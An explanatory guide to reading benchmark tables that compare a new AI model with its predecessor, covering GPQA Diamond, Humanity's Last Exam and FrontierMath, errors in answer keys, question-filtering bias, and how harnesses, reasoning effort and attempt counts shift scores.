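# How to read benchmark comparisons between a new AI model and its predecessor

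## What a comparison between two model generations consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the replies. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do. The answers that a benchmark's makers count as correct make up its answer key. When a company releases a new language model, it usually publishes a table comparing the scores of the new model, the successor, with those of the model it replaces, the predecessor. Both models normally come from the same company. These tables regularly include expert-level science exams.

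Two launches from the autumn of 2026 are typical. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its published figures included 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026). On the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model "a major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and a table of fourteen benchmarks followed thirty seconds after the first announcement, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. In the summary line of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credited the model with "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". A few hours later, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the new models were "better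 at coding, robotics, and science".

A reader who sees that the successor scored higher may infer that it is the better model, then that it is better at science, and many readers will add that it understands more science. Each inference needs its own check, because each can be false even when everything before it is true.

Even the step from a higher score to a better model takes some work. The software company Vellum copied these figures from Anthropic's table for an earlier pair of models, on a broad academic exam called Humanity's Last Exam:

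| Share of items correct | Fable 5 (predecessor) | Fable 5.1 (successor) |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| With tools | 63.8% | 65.0% |

The new model scored 3.1 points higher than the old one without tools and 1.2 points higher with them. Giving either model tools added between four and six points. A reader who compared the old model's score with tools (63.8%) to the new model's score without them (60.9%) would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse. Before treating a gap in scores as a difference between models, a reader has to know that both ran under the same conditions, that the answer key is right, that the gap is larger than chance would produce, and that neither model was trained on the questions.

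The claim that a new model is "better at science" than its predecessor goes beyond what the test measures. The whole gain may come from one subject or one kind of question, and a model that answers more exam questions correctly may not be more useful to a working chemist. "Understands more science" is a stronger claim still, because it is about how the model arrives at its answers, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

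### What the science tests contain

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is the test readers will meet most often. David Rein and colleagues introduced it in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. "Google-proof" means that skilled people from other fields get most of the questions wrong even with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access. On the full set these non-experts scored 34%, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, while experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards.

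Launch tables nearly always report GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond* by the testing company Vals AI, the subset consists of questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts did. The human scores for the full set therefore do not apply to the subset, although *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of another testing company, Artificial Analysis, presents them as if they did.

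Two expert scores are cited for Diamond itself. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for the expert validators, which is high partly because the makers had used the validators' answers to choose the questions. OpenAI recruited a new group of PhD holders in 2024, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report reposted as Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI's model o1 scored 77.3% on a single attempt per question, so the claim in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" depended on using the lower expert score as the baseline. The same announcement cautioned that the result showed only that the model was more proficient at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

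Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is much broader. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 outside experts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes its 2,500 items in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, with five or more options; the rest require a short exact answer. Around 14% include an image. In one item, the model must say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. In another, it must list all the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, following one medieval tradition of pronunciation.

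Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, while physics, chemistry, biology, and medicine together make up 27%. A model could therefore gain several points on HLE without improving at any laboratory science.

Early scores on HLE were low partly by design, with GPT-4o getting 2.7% and o1 8.0%. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed on it. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees cut to 2,500 public questions and a private test set, which the makers keep unpublished so that nobody can train a model on it. HLE also has no human baseline like GPQA's. The HLE consortium writes of a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but reports no score for people taking the exam. It says high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with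 verifiable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

Some newer tests are meant to be closer to research work. CritPt consists of research-level physics problems, each made up of several parts. The revised version has 70 problems, and the model may run code on a Linux computer with no internet connection. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 research workflows from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, written and reviewed by specialists. The model works as an agent, typing commands into a terminal and reading the output until it has finished the task. Artificial Analysis describes both tests but gives no human score for either. A fifth test, FigQA, is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks that Laurent and colleagues published in 2024. FigQA's questions are about figures in biology papers, so a model has to read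 plots and images as well as text.

### How an answer becomes a score

One GPQA item describes two quantum states with lifetimes of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the states apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly Planck's constant (divided by 2π) over the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s divided by 10⁻⁹ s, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ eV, and 10⁻⁴ eV is correct because it is the only one larger than the uncertainty.

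Before a model sees this item, the tester wraps it in instructions, which vary between testers. In Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public library of test code, the sample prompt requires a reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. Vals AI asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a closing sentence in a set form, and in a second version it puts five solved examples before the question. The order of the options also differs, so the right letter is A in the Inspect Evals prompt and C or D in the two Vals AI prompts. The harness is the software that supplies the prompt, tools and limits, and collects the replies.

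A model's reply can run to thousands of tokens (word fragments). Vals AI recorded an average of about 5,300 per item for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 20,600 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Occasionally a different model writes the reply. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety system passed about 8% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were scientific questions from tests such as GPQA and HLE.

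Next a short program extracts the answer, for instance by searching the reply for "answer is" followed by a letter in brackets. If it finds no match, the item counts as wrong, even if the model had worked out the right answer. A model can therefore score lower than it would by guessing. The research group Epoch AI measured 15% on GPQA Diamond for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b, two older models that often failed to put their answers in the required form, so these scores reflect their ability to follow instructions more than their knowledge of science.

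Grading a multiple-choice item means comparing one letter with the key. HLE's short answers are harder to grade, since a decimal and a fraction can be the same number, so the HLE consortium had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judge whether each reply matched the key. Each agent task in Terminal-Bench-Science has its own automatic tests, which the finished work passes or fails. CritPt answers can be numbers, formulas or working Python functions, and they go to an official grading server, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* calls rule-based graders "objective but brittle". A judge model handles unexpected wording better but is sometimes wrong.

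What remains is averaging. Let x be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With n items and k attempts at each,

pass@1 = (sum of all x) / (n × k).

Pass@1 is the share of items that the model answers correctly on a single attempt, averaged over the attempts if there are several. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes a run with five attempts at each of the 198 items, and the 990 answers are averaged into one pass@1 score. Epoch AI runs most models sixteen times. In a single run, each item is worth about half a percentage point, and chance visibly affects the score. For one run of Gemini 3 Pro, Inspect Evals reports 92.9% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error is how much a score, or a difference between two scores, typically varies by chance.

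Two other measures have similar names: pass@k is the share of items that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If a model gets an item right in three of five attempts, that item adds 0.6 to the count behind pass@1, 1 to the count behind pass@5, and 0 to the count behind pass^5. Companies sometimes also report a majority-vote score, which counts only the model's most common answer to each item. In OpenAI's 2024 figures for GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6% on single attempts and 56.1% by majority vote over 64 answers. Its successor, o1, scored 77.3% on single attempts and 78.0% by majority vote. The gain was therefore 26.7 points on single attempts and 21.9 points by majority vote.

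### From 39% to 96%

When GPQA came out in 2023, the best result for GPT-4 was 39%, closer to the non-experts' 34% than to the experts' 65%. By the autumn of 2026, the top scores on GPQA Diamond were close to 100%. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Vellum quotes OpenAI's own figure for Astra as 96.0%. A model that scores 96.3% misses about seven of the 198 questions, and some of those may be faulty.

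A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On the Vals AI leaderboard of September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, and the top seventeen models were within about three points, or six questions, of one another. Claude Fable 5 had 93.18% and its successor Fable 5.1 had 93.43%, a difference of half a question on average. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis now lists both GPQA Diamond and the full HLE as legacy evaluations, although it still uses a selection of 1,000 HLE items.

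Scores on HLE have more room to rise. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote that they intended it to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. In the figures Vellum collected from the September launch, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest published score on GPQA Diamond, so which of the two models looks "better at science" depends on the exam.

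### Terms for setting two scores side by side

A few more terms come up whenever someone compares a successor with its predecessor.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Everything testers do to draw performance out of a model, including prompts, tools, thinking time and repeated attempts | Tools took Fable 5.1 from 60.9% to 65.0% on HLE |
| Reasoning effort | The setting that governs how much a model thinks before it answers | GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond at the setting "xhigh" and 96.1% at "max" |
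| Paired comparison | A comparison that looks at how both models did on each item, and not only at the totals | A successor gets 12 items right that its predecessor missed, and misses 8 that its predecessor got right; the totals show only a gain of 4 |
| Contamination | Exposure of a model to test items, their answers or close variants before or during the test | A model with web search finds a page that prints an HLE question and its answer |
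| Training cutoff | The date after which nothing entered a model's training data | A model with a cutoff in March 2025 cannot have trained on questions written that May |
| Capability index | One number for a model's general ability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks | The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 5.0 combines nine evaluations, and its science category counts for a quarter |
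| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the quality that people say it measures | HLE might be a good measure of academic knowledge and a poor one of research ability |

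## Checking the questions and the answer key

Benchmark makers add, drop and rewrite questions without changing the benchmark's name, so two scores under the same name can come from different sets of questions. Readers of a launch table can start by looking for the version of each test or, if it isn't listed, the date of each score.

### Versions under one name

In January 2025, Phan and colleagues described Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a set of 3,000 questions. The organisers then ran a bug bounty and settled on 2,500 questions on 3 April, according to the wiki page *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* on systems-analysis.ru. HLE scores from February and May 2025 are therefore based on different sets of questions. Some testers also leave out the questions with images, which makes a third set.

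On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index as saturated. In version 5 of the index, announced on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions from the exam's original makers, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on HLE in its launch figures and 64% on HLE-Diamond. If those two scores were listed under different model names, they would look like a gain of about seven points from one model to the next.

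The same update introduced CritPt v2, the revised version of the physics test. Artificial Analysis uses a private subset of 40 of its problems. A predecessor's CritPt score from before the update can't be compared with a new model's score from after it, because the problems may differ and the predecessor may not have had a tool for running code.

An index can also change between versions. On one index, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5. The two versions combine different tests, so the wider gap isn't evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

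A revision that barely changes the typical model's score can still distort the comparison between two particular models. When Artificial Analysis cleaned up AA-Omniscience, its own test of knowledge and made-up answers, models lost 2 points on average, but the median loss was only 0.6. This gap suggests that a few models lost much more than the rest.

Companies sometimes copy the predecessor's score from its launch table instead of running the old model again. If the test's makers revised it between the two launches, the copied score is for the older version of the test. A reader can check for copying by comparing the score with the one in the older table.

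### How many answers are wrong

Some questions may be faulty even when both models took the same test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts the faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key, and grading errors. In one group of mathematics questions, a model that calculated correctly was marked wrong because the key treated depreciation at a "constant rate" as a straight line, although a constant percentage loss produces a curve.

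FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, ran the best-known audit of a science test, which Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. An agent called Crow and independent experts compared the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with published research. FutureHouse estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. About half had support in the literature, and around 20% depended on interpretation. One disputed question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and calculations suggest that the element would be a solid rather than a gas.

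Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, which found that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the whole public set and on about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The gap between 18% and 29% comes partly from the threshold for calling an item bad. When the HLE team counted every item with at least one dissenting reviewer, the 18% rose to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The two groups also used different standards, since an answer can conflict with a published paper and still be the one most experts would give. Neither figure counts proven errors, because a dissenting expert or a published paper may be wrong.

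*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit and covers all 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each question and each answer separately, and several AI models tried every item eight times to show where their answers differed from the key. In-house experts made the final decisions and passed 668 items unchanged. For another 1,143, two independent teams proposed repairs and the in-house experts settled on a corrected version. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved, often because the question rested on unstated assumptions or needed a specialist.

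One repaired item is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up language models. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with a probability equal to the target's probability for that word divided by the draft's, capped at 1. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model is both draft and target. The ratio is then exactly 1, but the answer key listed "less than 1" because its writer was thinking of tiny numerical differences between the routines that run on a graphics chip.

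These counts cover nearly three quarters of HLE, but not all of those items had faults that affect a score. In some of the 1,143 repaired items, only the explanation attached to the answer was wrong. The published results suggest that the question or answer changed in about 26% of the text items. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those items and 9.95 points on the whole text set. Unchanged items add nothing to the gain, so the changed ones must make up about 9.95 / 38.04 of the set. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and two Claude models give the same share.

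That estimate could be too low, because faulty items may remain among the unresolved ones. It could also be too high, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to find suspicious items and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give. They all work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, although the corrections did not move Qwen up the ranking.

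GPQA Diamond is much cleaner, as expected of a set built from questions that expert validators had already answered in line with the key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts work through all 198 questions and marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, an original validator had already expressed doubt.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reaches a similar number using only statistics. Strong models do better than weak ones on a sound item, so if they do worse, the answer key may be wrong. Six of the 165 GPQA Diamond items in the analysis (3.6%) show this reversed pattern. But a tempting wrong option can also produce it, because weak models guess at random and are right a quarter of the time, while stronger models choose the tempting option. GPQA's writers included such options on purpose,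 so the pattern alone doesn't show that the keys to these six items are wrong.

Expert vetting at the start offers only limited protection against errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. FrontierMath tests mathematics, so its scores are not evidence about science. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full human review, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Together, these made up 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that all scores rose and the rankings stayed similar.

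Where answers are formulas or short phrases, the grader can mark them wrongly even if the key is right. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two judge models grade the same replies to a cleaned set of 4,181 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The older judge, Omni-Judge, often failed to recognize that two expressions were equal, even when they differed only in how far a fraction was simplified. Mathematicians examined a sample of the cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Excluding faulty problems, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the sampled cases.

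On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than the newer judge did and Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place under the newer judge. A company that graded the predecessor with one judge and the successor with another could produce a gap of several points even if the two models were equally capable.

### What a faulty key does to a gain

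Let e be the share of bad items in a test, p a model's accuracy on the good items, and q the share of bad items on which its answer happens to match the faulty key. Out of n items, (1 − e)n are good, and the model earns credit on a fraction p of those. It also earns credit on a fraction q of the en bad ones. Dividing by n gives the observed score:

S = (1 − e)p + eq

For a predecessor (1) and a successor (2), the observed gain is

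S₂ − S₁ = (1 − e)(p₂ − p₁) + e(q₂ − q₁)

If e is 18%, the HLE team's figure, and neither model ever matches a wrong answer (q = 0), the highest possible score is 82%. A predecessor that gets half of the good items right scores 41%, and a successor that gets 60% right scores 49.2%. The table therefore shows a gain of 8.2 points instead of the real 10. Under these assumptions, a faulty key shrinks every gain by the same proportion and does not change the models' order.

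However, assuming q = 0 is too simple. The *HLE-Verified* results for two successive Claude models show what happens when q differs. The last row of the table applies the formula to the published scores, with e = 0.26.

| Text items in HLE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items, original version | 30.0% | 39.0% | 9.0 |
| All items, corrected version | 38.8% | 46.8% | 8.0 |
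| Changed items only, original version | 14.2% | 20.0% | 5.8 |
| Changed items only, corrected version | 48.2% | 50.2% | 2.0 |
| Unchanged items only (calculated) | 35.6% | 45.6% | 10.0 |

Here the faulty items made the gain look a point larger than it was on the corrected exam. On those items, Opus 4.6 matched the original key more often than its predecessor did (20.0% against 14.2%), and most of that advantage disappeared after the repairs. The newer model may have been better at guessing the intended meaning of unclear questions, or some of the answers may have been in its training data, which would need separate tests to check. Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead on both versions of the exam.

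All seven models in the published table also kept the same order after the corrections, but the gaps between them changed. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 5.6 points on the original exam and by 3.5 on the corrected one. A reader can trust the direction of a large gain on HLE much more than its exact size.

The formula can also show which version of a test produced a score. The old FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI later corrected 12 and removed seven. With those 19 bad problems, a model that solved every sound problem and matched none of the wrong answers in the key would have scored 62%. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported Tier 4 scores of 97.6% for the new model and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are so far above 62% that they almost certainly come from the corrected version. The new model's score also fits the corrected version's 41 private problems, since 40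 out of 41 is 97.6%.

If the predecessor's score had come from the old version, the table would have been misleading. A model that solves 80% of sound problems would have scored about 50% on the old Tier 4 and about 80% on the new one, so its score would have risen 30 points even though the model had not improved.

Errors in an answer key can also look like limits of the models. Before the correction, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that any model had solved in any run, and found 57%. It estimated that the total would stay below 70% even with many more runs of all those models. The correction later left 58% of the original problems unchanged. These are not necessarily the same problems that the models had solved, but many of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably unsolvable as written or had a wrong answer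 in the key.

### Scores close to the ceiling

If seven of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are flawed, 96.5% are valid. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, just below that. If the questions it missed were the seven flawed ones, its successor could gain at most a fraction of a point by answering more valid questions correctly. But Astra may have matched the answer key on some flawed questions and missed the same number of valid ones, and we can't tell which happened from the total score.

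Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" and described the usual design of such tests (text only, easy to grade, solvable by an expert in several hours) as obsolete. A large drop in a model's GPQA Diamond score would still be a warning sign, but a rise from 95% to 96% is a difference of two questions, which is fewer than the number in dispute.

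Faulty questions also make up a growing share of those that models still get wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 answer keys without knowing how other models had answered. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then re-examined every objection. Among the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with one another, the second reviewer upheld 60 objections (13%). Among the questions that all twelve models missed, there were 94 on which at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the reviewer upheld objections to 59 of these (63%). These figures are provisional until clinicians have reviewed the questions, because the auditor was also a model and may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it supported.

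Sometimes a model scores higher than the estimated share of valid items. Suppose 18% of a test's items are bad and a model scores 90%. Good items can account for at most 82 points, so at least 8 points must come from the bad ones. The model must therefore have matched the answer key on at least 8/18, or 44%, of the bad items.

The most innocent explanation is that the auditors were too strict. Many flawed items can still be answered. One GPQA question on quantum computing refers to the Kraus operators of a state, although only a process acting on states has them. An expert validator pointed out the mistake, but a physicist can still find the intended answer by eliminating the options that break basic rules. If most of the flagged items are like this, e is smaller than the audit's estimate and the high score is genuine.

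Otherwise the model is reproducing mistakes. It might have learned which errors question writers tend to make, or the answer key might have been in its training data. In both cases, the extra points don't reflect greater knowledge of science.

Correcting the key and rescoring the same model can help separate these explanations. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did this for a test in which models choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Experts had changed the official answer on 211 items. A model that had memorised the old answers would have lost points on those items, but GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 and lost it on five. It had evidently been giving the better answer on most of them before the correction. If a model's score fell after such a correction, readers would have good reason to doubt the original score.

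### How the makers chose the items

Makers of difficult benchmarks often discard any question that current models can answer. This keeps the test hard, but it also biases any comparison with the models used for filtering.

If a test's makers remove the questions that the old model answered correctly, its score from that filtering run can't be fairly compared with a new model's score. For example, the old model might have a 20% chance of getting each of 1,000 candidate questions right. The makers try every question on it once and throw away the 200 or so it answers correctly, so it scores zero on the remaining 800. A new model of exactly the same ability would get about 160 of those 800 right, or 20%. Comparing that 20% with the old model's 0% would suggest a large advance where there was none. The old model would also score about 20% if the makers ran it again, because its misses the first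 time were partly bad luck. A fair comparison therefore requires running the old model again on the finished test.

The old score recovers more when the model is less consistent. If the model always solves the same 200 questions and never solves the other 800, it will score zero again on a second run of the finished test. Real models are less consistent than that, so their scores partly recover.

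Running the predecessor again doesn't remove all of the bias. Two equally able models might each reliably solve 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, with 300 solved by both. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 500 questions that the first model can't solve, the second model will solve 200 of them and score 40%, while the first will score zero however often they run it. Some of a successor's lead may come from this effect if the makers filtered the questions with its predecessor before the successor existed. The best check is a second test that nobody filtered against either model.

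Among science exams, HLE is the main example of a benchmark whose questions were filtered against the leading models of the time. A predecessor from that period starts at a disadvantage on it. A comparison between two models from 2026 is fairer, because neither existed when the questions were chosen.

The same kind of filter also lets through nearly every question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. About 13,000 of HLE's 70,000 attempted questions passed the filter. If 5% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, they would number about 3,500, or 27% of the questions that passed. Human reviewers then had to find them, but their instructions did not require them to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse blamed the high error rate in chemistry and biology on this way of selecting questions,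 and the arithmetic makes that plausible.

Benchmark makers can reduce both problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, accepted a question only if no more than three of five models answered it correctly. Contributors also had to write out a full solution, which exposed mistakes in several of their own answers. After testing the models, the authors rechecked every question that none of them had solved, since those questions are the most likely to have wrong answer keys.

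The hard subset of CritPt v2 was selected in the other direction. Artificial Analysis started with 70 physics problems and removed the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in all five attempts. A record of 35 successes out of 35 is unlikely to be luck, since even a problem with a 90% chance of being solved on each attempt would have only about a 2.5% chance of producing one. The removed problems also could not separate those seven models, which all had full marks on them.

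Removing problems that both models can solve changes the gap between their scores in percentage points. If the predecessor solves 20 of the 40 remaining problems and its successor solves 26, the scores are 50% and 65%, a gain of 15 points. Adding back the 30 problems that both can solve gives 50 and 56 out of 70, or 71% and 80%, a gain of just under 9 points. The successor solves six more problems both times, so counts of items are safer than percentages for comparing a gain on the hard subset with a gain on the full set.

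## Matching the conditions under which the two models were run

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, ran GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, so it isn't a science test. But the 37-point gap between two scores for the same model is larger than most of the gains OpenAI reported for Astra over its predecessor.

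A benchmark score depends on both the model and its elicitation, meaning the time, tools and instructions the testers give it. A model may fail a question because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not give it what it needed to show that ability. A successor can therefore score higher than its predecessor because it is a better model, because it had better elicitation, or both.

### How much each setting matters

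Prompt wording matters less than many readers expect, at least on multiple-choice exams. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found that they use different prompts and different default temperatures, ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings, so these differences may be due to chance.

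The harness matters far more when a model works as an agent, because it determines which tools the model has and what it remembers between steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. Epoch AI found nothing that affected scores on this kind of test more.

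ARC Prize's two harnesses show how such a difference arises. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each, and published the score and the total cost:

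| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points with the standard harness and less than one point with the adapter. The effect of one setting depends on the others, so a reader can't subtract the gain from higher effort measured with one harness from a score obtained with another.

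Reasoning effort also greatly affects scores on tests closer to ordinary work. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 with low effort and 58 with max on the October 2026 version of its index, while the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points between the same two settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20. Science makes up a quarter of the index, so these totals don't show how much of each rise was in science. With differences this large, a table comparing a predecessor at low effort with a successor at max could report a gain of over 20 points between two equally capable models.

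Token limits can undo the benefit of higher reasoning effort, because a reply that stops before the final answer counts as wrong. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond answers, and several companies that host it set lower limits.

Epoch AI named the API provider, the company whose servers run the model for the tester, as the biggest source of variation in scores overall. Some providers returned empty or truncated replies, and others rejected requests when traffic was heavy. One never received the effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. The experiment probably overstates how much these problems affect scores in careful testing, because Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong after repeated API errors. In its regular work, it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

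Provider problems mostly affect open-weight models, which many companies host. They were worse for the recent GLM-4.6 than for the established Qwen3, so an independent test in the first days after launch can make an open-weight successor look weaker than it is. Testers usually access closed models such as Claude and GPT through the developer, but the type of connection can still affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a customer-service test, differed by 23 points between its own API and the standard format that many testers use.

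Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. SRE-Bench, which is about security rather than science, asks a model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported these results:

| | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (predecessor) | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (successor) | 88.0% | 99.2% |

The gain is 32.1 points when both models get one attempt and 30.5 when both get up to four. Comparing the successor's four attempts with the predecessor's single attempt would inflate the gain to 43.3 points. Changing the grader or the separate model that plays the customer in tau-bench can create a similar mismatch.

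### Developers' own scores and independent ones

Developers choose most of these settings themselves, which gives them many ways to favor a new model, but their published scores on GPQA Diamond show little sign of this. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different company. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The widest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

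This check could easily have missed a small bias, because Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of two to three points. Seven of the eight published scores came from the models' developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That could be chance, but it is close to the entire 1.4-point gain that OpenAI reported on GPQA Diamond from GPT-5.6 Sol (94.6%) to GPT-6 Astra (96.0%). Such a bias would largely cancel out if one company ran both models in the same way, but not if a reader took the successor's score from the developer and the predecessor's from an independent tester.

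In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55% over sixteen runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

Two evaluators whose scores agree on a multiple-choice exam may still get different scores on agent tasks, where the harness has more influence. But in one recent result on Terminal-Bench-Science, the scores were close. OpenAI reported 64.6% for Astra and Artificial Analysis measured 63%, a difference of about one task out of 70.

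Published scores can also change after a launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of the Astra launch page and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the harness, the run and the checkpoint (the saved version of the model). Anyone who copies a score from a launch page should therefore note the date.

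### Safeguards as a hidden condition

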